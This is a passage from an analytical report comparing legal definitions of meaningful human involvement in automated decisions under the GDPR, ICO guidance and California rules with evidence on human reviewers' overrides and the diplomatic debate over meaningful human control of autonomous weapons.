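- Ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient.
- The involvement comes before the organisation applies the decision to anyone.

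When the ICO asked for an active part, it restored an element of Bygrave's test that it had dropped in 2017. The training requirement goes further than the Working Party's "competence" because it makes clear that even an experienced credit officer would fail without knowing what the score measures.

The rule on spot checks fits the assembly's view of sampling. Checking a few decisions may be a sound way to supervise a system, but it does not involve a human in the others. The rule on timing excludes, in Britain, the position CIPL argued for in 2017, that human participation at any point in the process should count. A check made after the refusal has gone out can still be valuable, but it counts as one of the safeguards rather than as human involvement in the decision.

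The ICO also proposes a broad meaning for "decision". Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, by another law firm, describes it as "expansive" and covering "a conclusion or outcome". The rules could then cover the software's cut in the bank's competition for start-up loans, because the 1,700 applicants below the cut have received an outcome. An organisation would have to look for human involvement at each stage, not only at the end.

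Organisations seem to need guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO has also found that many recruiters are probably relying on solely automated decisions. If employers don't realise that their process is automated, they are unlikely to offer the safeguards.

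### The EU's proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would keep the word "solely" in Article 22 but change the text around it. One change is meant to make clear that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

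The other change, to the exception for contracts, matters more in practice. The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, which can rule out the exception where a person could decide just as well. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank could use the exception even then. A separate EDRi (2026) paper argued that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

The member states' early compromise text seemed to drop the changes to Article 22, but they returned to the article in a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June. Its recital on Article 22 again refers to a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, but appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts: the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from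 automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one, which means comparing automated methods with each other and no longer with a human decision.

If the final law keeps this wording, many lenders could fully automate their decisions without asking for explicit consent. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention under paragraph 3, which covers decisions made under the contract exception. As in Britain, lenders would have less reason to add a token reviewer, and applicants would depend more on the review they can request afterwards. The change would not go as far as the British law, because the EU would still require one of the three exceptions.

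Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the negotiating position that the member states agreed in October 2026, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Their objections seem to have had little to do with automated decisions. Germany had wanted an impact assessment beforehand and fewer limits on cookie banners. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position.

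Members of Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group. The federation is lobbying for the reform, but it has no obvious reason to invent a delay. Parliament's vote, expected in February 2027, may therefore slip, and national leaders look unable to meet their goal of agreeing the package by the end of 2026.

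### California's definition

California reached a similar standard without the word "meaningful". The state's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

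Human involvement has three parts. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any part is missing, the rules apply, and the business must generally give people notice, a way to opt out and access to information about how it used the technology. In some cases, the business can let people appeal to a human reviewer instead of offering the opt-out, and the reviewer must meet similar requirements.

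An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score on which a careful loan officer relies heavily. The SCHUFA judgment may cover such a score in Europe. The agency dropped the wording, so a business in California can now avoid these rules by involving a qualified person.

| Source | What the person must be able to do | What the person must actually do | When |
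|---|---|---|---|
| Working Party, 2018 | Change the decision, with authority and competence | Consider all the relevant data and influence the result | Before the decision |
| Global Privacy Assembly, 2025 | Act independently, with a clear role, training, time and information | Carry out the assigned role diligently and document decisions | Before the person feels the effects |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not specified | Take a meaningful part, judged partly by the extent of profiling | In the taking of the decision |
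| ICO draft, 2026 | Understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Take an active part, beyond ad hoc spot checks | Before the organisation applies the decision |
| California, 2025 | Interpret the output, and make or change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | No separate rule |

The sources agree most closely on knowledge and on the power to depart from the machine's result. The senior credit officer who studies every file but always defers to the program is still the hardest person to classify. The officer fails the Working Party's test but might well count as human involvement in California, where the definition requires analysis and authority but does not separately require that the analysis affect anything. Applying the assembly's resolution would mean looking at the bank, and at whether it had made the officer afraid to disagree.

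## Whether human reviewers correct machine outputs

When regulators and legislators define meaningful human involvement, they assume that a person with authority, competence and the relevant data will notice when the machine is wrong. This assumption is hard to check because organisations often know how many of the machine's results their staff change, but seldom know how many of the machine's results were wrong.

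### What an override rate can show

Suppose the bank's program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would have repaid the loan. Two analysts each reverse 20 of the refusals, an override rate of 2%. The first analyst reverses 10 refusals that were wrong and 10 that were correct. The second picks 20 at random without reading the files and, since one refusal in 20 is wrong, can expect to correct about one error.

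| Reviewer | Refusals reversed | Errors corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reads the files | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Reverses at random | 20 | About 1 | About 19 | About 68 |
| Never makes a mistake | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst who reads the files clearly has some skill, because half of the reversals are right, compared with one in 20 if they were made at random. But the wrong reversals cancel out the right ones, so the bank ends up with as many wrong decisions as if a clerk had confirmed every output. The reversals still do some good if refusing a reliable applicant is worse than lending to an unreliable one, but the bank and its applicants may disagree about which is worse.

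Even a perfect reviewer would agree with the program 95% of the time. To judge an agreement rate, the bank would have to know how many refusals were wrong, which is hard to find out because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring, where a program's developer and the employer using it may define fairness differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

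### Polish job centres and Spanish risk scores

The best-known field figures are override rates, and most are old. In 2014 Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital-rights group in Warsaw, collected statistics from 100 labour offices for its report on the scheme. Clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, according to the figure usually quoted from that period.

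The clerks had little faith in the program, so automation bias may not explain why they left its profiles alone. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, so the clerks may instead have lacked the practical authority to do so. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal, so they could do little about their profiles either. The government later decided to scrap the system.

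Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. A police officer goes through a form with the woman who has reported him, and a formula turns the answers into a score, which determines how closely the police protect her. Officers may raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) mentions no way to lower it in the version it describes. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

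Officials gave a similar figure ten years later, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, also reports 95%. All three figures may come from the same count, so they are not necessarily independent.

According to Spain's interior ministry, about 14% of the women whom VioGén placed at low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those at negligible risk. To protect all the low-risk women who were harmed again, officers would have had to raise at least one in seven low scores, but they changed only about one in 20 scores overall. A later assault doesn't prove that the score was wrong, because some women correctly placed at low risk will still be assaulted. It also doesn't prove that a careful officer could have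 foreseen the assault.

Some officers were probably not in a position to see errors in VioGén's risk assessments. AlgorithmWatch reported that the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two main police forces, had 654 agents in its specialised teams for women and children in 2017, while close to 30,000 police officers and other agents had access to VioGén in 2018. These figures may not describe current practice, because the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

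A similar figure comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the inmate and enter risk factors, the program calculates a risk level, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether it fits. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' result matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This was one official's estimate, made about eleven years after the launch, not a published count.

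Some of the agreement is expected, because staff use their judgement when they enter the risk factors that determine the score. Still, an official report from 2014 showed that RisCanvi had rated 43% of the inmates who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. Validators who changed one result in 20 could have corrected only a small part of those ratings. The comparison is rough, because the Catalan authorities later adjusted the tool to reduce false alarms.

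EU law has a separate data-protection directive for police and criminal justice, so Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to the two Spanish systems. But the staff who use them have much the same task as the bank's analyst.

### Swedish caseworkers compared with their algorithm

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a study of Sweden's public employment service, comes much closer to showing whether overrides help, because it uses data from 2022 to estimate what would have happened without them. The service uses a program that predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work. The program recommends coaching, training or similar support for those at highest risk of long-term unemployment, and the rest look for work on their own. A caseworker talks to the jobseeker and can depart from the recommendation.

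The comparison was possible because the booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Jobseekers pick a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get. If one caseworker's jobseekers do better than another's, it is therefore unlikely that the first caseworker had easier cases.

Rambjer examined whether support went to the people who needed it most. If it did, the people left to search alone should be those who find work easily. The employment rate of people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimated it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the program's recommendations. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the program on this measure. Caseworkers' departures from the recommendations also lowered employment overall.

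The caseworkers had to record a reason for some of their departures from the machine's output. When the reason was that someone would find work easily, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer concludes that the caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well as making mistakes.

One of those aims may have been fairness. The program recommended support to immigrants more often than their prospects of finding work justified, and caseworkers gave more of the places to people born in Sweden. This corrected a bias in the program, but employment fell among the people born in Sweden and stayed the same among immigrants.

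The caseworkers met each jobseeker, had information the program lacked and could overrule it, so they would probably pass the Working Party's test. Most of them still did worse than the program on the measure of need. These results don't show that a lender's staff would do more harm than good, because the average effect was small and choosing who gets coaching is different from refusing a loan.

### What the ICO found about British recruiters

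The most recent evidence about practice comes from the ICO, which spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's report, *Recruitment rewired*, stresses that the exercise was not an audit or investigation. It names no employers and doesn't say how many fell short. According to Inside Privacy, the report came out on 31 March 2026, the same day as the draft guidance on automated decisions.

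Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. It typically scored each candidate's suitability, and hiring managers were supposed to look at the scores and choose who went on to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

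The law can therefore treat two applicants for the same job differently. A manager considers the successful candidate's answers, while the software in effect rejects the other candidate. A safeguard should work the other way round, because the rejected candidate most needs somebody to check the score.

Managers probably work this way to save time. One of the ICO's examples is a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Reading each one for three minutes would take 500 hours, and the company bought the software to avoid that. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between efficient hiring and meaningful involvement in every decision, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

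Organisations describe their own practice more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% said they did so significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered all kinds of AI use, so it does not contradict the ICO's findings about recruiters. An employer in the red, amber and green example could also truthfully say that it checks outputs, because somebody reads the green candidates' answers. The ICO also cites a background-checking company's figure that 37% of 1,000 human-resources professionals surveyed reported automating rejections entirely.

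### Experiments with biased advice

Experimenters can avoid the main problem with the field figures, because they can choose the advice and compare people who receive it with people who don't. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in the summer of 2023, when it recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

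The applicants were 528 members of the public who, earlier that year, had added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both. The generic program strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which program had made them, and warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

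The professionals followed the two programs equally often, but not very often. Even when the program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the program.

But the biased advice still changed the results. Without a program, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women and Italians. A regulator looking only at the override rate would have judged these reviewers very independent and missed the effect of the program's bias on their decisions.

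The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a program. The choices in the experiment were artificial and had little at stake, so the 55% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a real recruiter would follow a score. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because they differed only in the advice they received.

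In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice selectively, when it matches a stereotype they already hold. They call this selective adherence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that conflicted with it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

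In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

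The third experiment bears most directly on officials because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. It found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but exposure to the scandal was not randomized, so the result may instead reflect other differences between civil servants and the general public.

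### Advice from language models

A score or grade gives a reviewer little to read, but a language model can also write a fluent justification. That justification might help the reviewer find a mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that people often fail to filter out errors in this kind of advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They modelled the AI's racial preferences on those of real systems. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates from all groups equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

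These participants complied much more than those in the Joint Research Centre's study. This may be because the CVs were of similar quality, so participants had no strong evidence against the recommendation. If so, the result is most relevant to borderline cases, in which a reviewer has the least evidence besides the machine's suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Doctors with correct advice scored about 85% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored about 73%. The sample was small, but these reviewers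 had professional expertise, freedom to disagree and training in the technology.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, draws a more radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

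1. Policymakers allow a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. People are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore gives false reassurance, and governments adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.
4. When such a tool causes harm, the agency and the company that supplied it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

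Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

AlgorithmWatch reported that an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi score, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases". The validators' formal role therefore protects the score from challenge, even though they rarely change it.

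The tool also had faults that individual review could hardly fix. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), an external audit in 2024 found that the tool missed many people who went on to reoffend and that its false alarm rates differed between Spaniards and foreigners. A validator who sees one inmate at a time can't see a difference between groups. Singh and Castillo trained new models on about 17,500 releases, 17 times as much data as the current version uses. The new models were more accurate and treated groups more equally. In this case, rebuilding the tool would probably do more good than asking the validators to try harder.

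The second premise is too broad. The staff who check European air-passenger data, for example, found that most of the software's matches were wrong. Nobody knows how many false matches they missed, but they clearly did not accept every result automatically. Their task suits human review unusually well because errors are so common that checkers expect them, and checkers can often use official records to confirm whether a match concerns the right person. The bank's analyst has neither advantage if only one refusal in 20 is wrong and nobody can look up who would have repaid.

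The third premise depends on what would replace the human. Green envisions a government that must prove its tool works before using it. But in 2026 Britain weakened the incentive to employ a reviewer and did not require such proof, and lenders there can now openly automate most refusals. Abandoning the requirement for human involvement would reduce the false reassurance but would not by itself keep flawed tools out of use.

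### Whether better conditions make better reviewers

The evidence that organisations can make human review work by doing it better is more limited than regulators' lists of criteria suggest. Defenders of human review usually blame its failures on how organisations carry it out. They say that reviewers are hurried, poorly trained and given bad screens, that they rarely find out whether they were right, and that review would work if organisations fixed these problems. Regulators' lists rest on the same idea.

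Training has the most direct evidence of any remedy, but the results are mixed. The doctors in Pakistan made more mistakes when given flawed advice, even though they had taken a training course. The experiment had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course. Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a test of their own unconscious associations before screening CVs were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Awareness may also explain why the Dutch civil servants avoided selective adherence. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, professionals who had been warned about the generic program followed it as often as others followed the fair one.

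That experiment also casts some doubt on whether explanations will let reviewers spot a bad recommendation. The screen showed how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, so anyone using the generic program could see that being a woman lowered the grade. People in the interviews asked instead for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases, and clear guidelines on when to override. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

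None of these experiments varied how much time people had. Time probably matters for an analyst with 40 seconds per file, because nobody can weigh evidence they haven't read. But having enough time doesn't ensure good decisions. The Swedish caseworkers met with each jobseeker, and most still did worse than the program at directing support to those who needed it.

An organisation could also choose its reviewers more carefully. If a fifth of Swedish caseworkers beat the program on need, the employment service could let only those caseworkers override its decisions. Some of them may just have been lucky in 2022, so the service would need to check whether they beat the program again the following year.

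The planted errors that the Global Privacy Assembly recommends would help with all of this, and the experiment with the doctors was in effect such a test. The two analysts at the bank have the same override rate, but the one who reads the files would catch about 10 of 50 planted errors, and the one who reverses refusals at random would catch about one. The bank could repeat the test after a training course or with a new screen to see whether the analysts catch more, though planting errors doesn't necessarily make anyone a better reviewer. It would also have to count the correct refusals they reverse, or it might reward an analyst just for reversing more refusals.

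## Meaningful human control of weapons, compared element by element

Campaigners against autonomous weapons and data-protection authorities feared much the same failure, that a person would approve what a machine proposes without knowing whether it is right. Both used the word "meaningful" to rule this out. But a commander often has to decide at a different moment from a bank clerk, and about something other than one person's file, so the two must do different things for their role to count as meaningful.

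### Why Article 36 added the adjective

By 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control. The group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots*, a paper on government policy, that the promise was unclear until the government explained what the human had to do. The group wanted "meaningful" control over each individual attack, and in its papers that year it named three things this should include. The operator and the people planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target is proposed, and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive act. Whoever assesses the information and launches the attack has to be accountable for the outcome.

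The best-known explanation of "meaningful" comes from *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper by the researcher Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes. They started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

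Without an adjective, "human control" could include this button-presser, just as "human intervention" in the GDPR could include a clerk who clicks "confirm". Roff and Moyes and the Working Party both added "meaningful" because the terms alone were too easy to satisfy, but they stressed different faults. Roff and Moyes's operator may be completely free not to fire and still lack meaningful control, because the operator doesn't understand the situation. The Working Party first required that the reviewer have influence over the result, then added competence and consideration of the relevant data.

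In 2016, Article 36 also explained why it preferred "meaningful" to the alternatives. It considered "appropriate" too dependent on context, and "effective" and "sufficient" too focused on outcomes. It also argued that "meaningful" suggests human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic. That last reason fits data-protection law poorly, because most of the reviewers there are administrators of some kind.

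### How much control is enough

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any tanks it finds. Roff and Moyes proposed four elements of meaningful human control, and all four apply to this mission. First, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so the commander needs to know how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank. Second, the user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context, including whether farmers are at work in the valley. Third, people must judge and act in time and be able to intervene, for instance by recalling the drone when a column of refugees appears. Fourth, somebody must be accountable for what happens.

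Roff and Moyes looked for control during an attack, but also beforehand, in design and training, and afterwards, in the procedures for holding people responsible. A person can control an individual attack without approving every shot. One attack can include strikes on several tanks, but a drone may not begin new attacks by itself.

These elements don't settle how reliable the drone has to be or how quickly the commander must be able to recall it. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that no single answer would suit every weapon. They wanted the required control to vary with the weapon and its use, and drew on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

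1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the stricter levels by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. A ship's defences against incoming missiles are an obvious candidate, since no sailor could select each missile manually.

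At every level, the human would have to fill three roles. They must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. They must be close enough to the decision for a court to hold them responsible. And because a machine is not a moral agent, the human must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These roles matter because the scale alone would not exclude a token human. An operator at level 3 who approves whatever appears on the screen is in the right place in the procedure but could not stop a malfunction.

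The bank's clerk also works at level 3. However, the Working Party set the same requirements for every decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether it refuses a loan or a housing benefit. A graded test might require a second reviewer when someone could lose their home, and accept a quicker review of a small loan. The guidelines allow this in practice, since they set no minimum review time, but they provide no scale for matching the review to the stakes.

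### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

The United States never adopted Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". A 2012 US military directive had already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many later disputes have been about which of these words to keep. Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has led the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

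Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how the chair of the talks tried to reconcile two positions. Some states held that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires "meaningful human control", a phrase that others took to imply constant human decision-making. Other states held that the necessary human involvement depends on the circumstances. The chair proposed "context-appropriate" human judgement and control as a compromise, and by 2025 most states supported it. The group Article 36 had rejected almost exactly this idea in 2016, preferring "meaningful" because it did not depend on context.

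States agreed on the wording but disagreed about its legal force. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered human judgement and control an implicit requirement of existing law. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply with it. In March 2026 several states pressed for binding language covering a weapon's whole life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

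The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), partly explained what the compromise means. Those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. The two-hour limit on the drone in the valley and its instruction to attack only tanks would therefore be part of the control.

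The phrase changed again in the group's final week, which ended on 4 September 2026. The chair suggested "control and human judgment" in place of "human judgment and control". In the older order "human" describes both nouns, but in the new one it clearly describes only "judgment". Software that keeps a drone inside a set area could then count as control, even though no person is exercising it at the time. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows that delegates understood the difference. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could lead people to assume ongoing human control over the system. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human, and Britain answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need.

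Under another proposal, people would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore pointed out that missiles can arrive within seconds, too fast for anybody to intervene meaningfully while an air-defence system is working. The Global Privacy Assembly has acknowledged the same problem with software that makes decisions too quickly for people to check. A ship's crew under attack cannot slow its software down or rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, as a taxi company can.

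The experts adopted their report by consensus that Friday. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair described control and human judgment as a requirement for ensuring compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But shortly before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

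Those negotiations have not begun. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

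*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of drafting. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would still have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold sharply criticises the outcome, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. According to both, the states did not settle the instrument's legal status.

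Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose its form. The word "meaningful" therefore remains in use mainly among those who want tighter rules. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force", and the ICRC repeated the phrase after the result.

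### The two notions side by side

The table compares the Working Party's test with meaningful human control as its supporters and the diplomatic drafts describe it.

| Question | Meaningful human involvement (GDPR) | Meaningful human control (weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | The data subject | Civilians above all, and combatants to a lesser extent |
| Who must act? | Someone with authority to change the decision, usually on the controller's staff | Planners, commanders and operators in a responsible chain of command |
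| What must they know? | The relevant data about this person and what the output means | How the system behaves, where it will operate and what effects to expect |
| When must they act? | After the machine's output and before the decision takes effect | Before the attack, with disputed duties during it |
| What follows if the human is missing? | Article 22 applies, and the controller needs an exception | Supporters consider the use of force unacceptable, but states disagree about whether existing law forbids it |
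| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, at least in part | Not when someone has died |
| Who enforces it? | Data-protection authorities and courts | Mainly the states that use the weapons |

Timing explains several of the other differences. The clerk sees a result about a known applicant and can compare it with the file. The commander launches the drone before it has found anything, so he or she has no result to check and can know only how the drone usually behaves and what is likely to be in the valley. This is why the GGE on LAWS asked for realistic simulations, training and limits on the mission, while the Working Party asked reviewers to consider the applicant's data.

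The ICRC told the experts in September that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Controlling the effects means anticipating, directing and limiting them. On that view, a commander can have meaningful control without ever seeing the tank that the drone destroys.

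The manager who sets the bank's cut-off score is in a similar position, but setting the score does not count as human involvement under the Working Party's test. So although a refused loan is a far smaller harm than a death, the GDPR can require more attention to each individual than the weapons standard does.

One reason for this odd result is that the GDPR has exceptions. A strict definition of human involvement does not end automated lending, because a bank with no time to read files can ask applicants for explicit consent. If diplomats defined control as strictly and then banned weapons without it, they would also ban missile defences that several of their countries already own. Another reason is that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A commander can make that judgement about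 a valley as a whole, whereas a lender has to decide about one applicant.

The gap narrows when a weapon proposes each target for approval. An operator at level 3 of Sharkey's scale sees a machine's output about a particular vehicle and can accept or reject it, just as the clerk can with a refusal. If the operator has 20 seconds and sees only a red square around the vehicle, the approval is open to the same objection as that of the analyst who sees only a score. A longer look at the video might reveal a red cross on the roof, just as opening the right folder would have revealed the applicant's letter about the hospital stay.

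### Who can complain, and what they can recover

An applicant who suspects token human review can ask for their data, complain to an authority and go to court. In an armed conflict, the people whom human control is meant to protect have no comparable procedure for asking how closely somebody watched a weapon. The GGE on LAWS gave this work to governments, which would carry out legal reviews of new weapons, keep commanders individually accountable and set up internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. Courts may try people for war crimes, but the charges concern what they did to the victims, and poor control of a weapon is at most part of the evidence.

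A bank also checks its own reviewers first, and the Amsterdam drivers found it hard to learn how a company works internally. But Uber had to defend its account of the Kraków team before judges who could order it to disclose information and pay a penalty. No authority with such powers supervises human control of weapons across states, and the November mandate does not create one.

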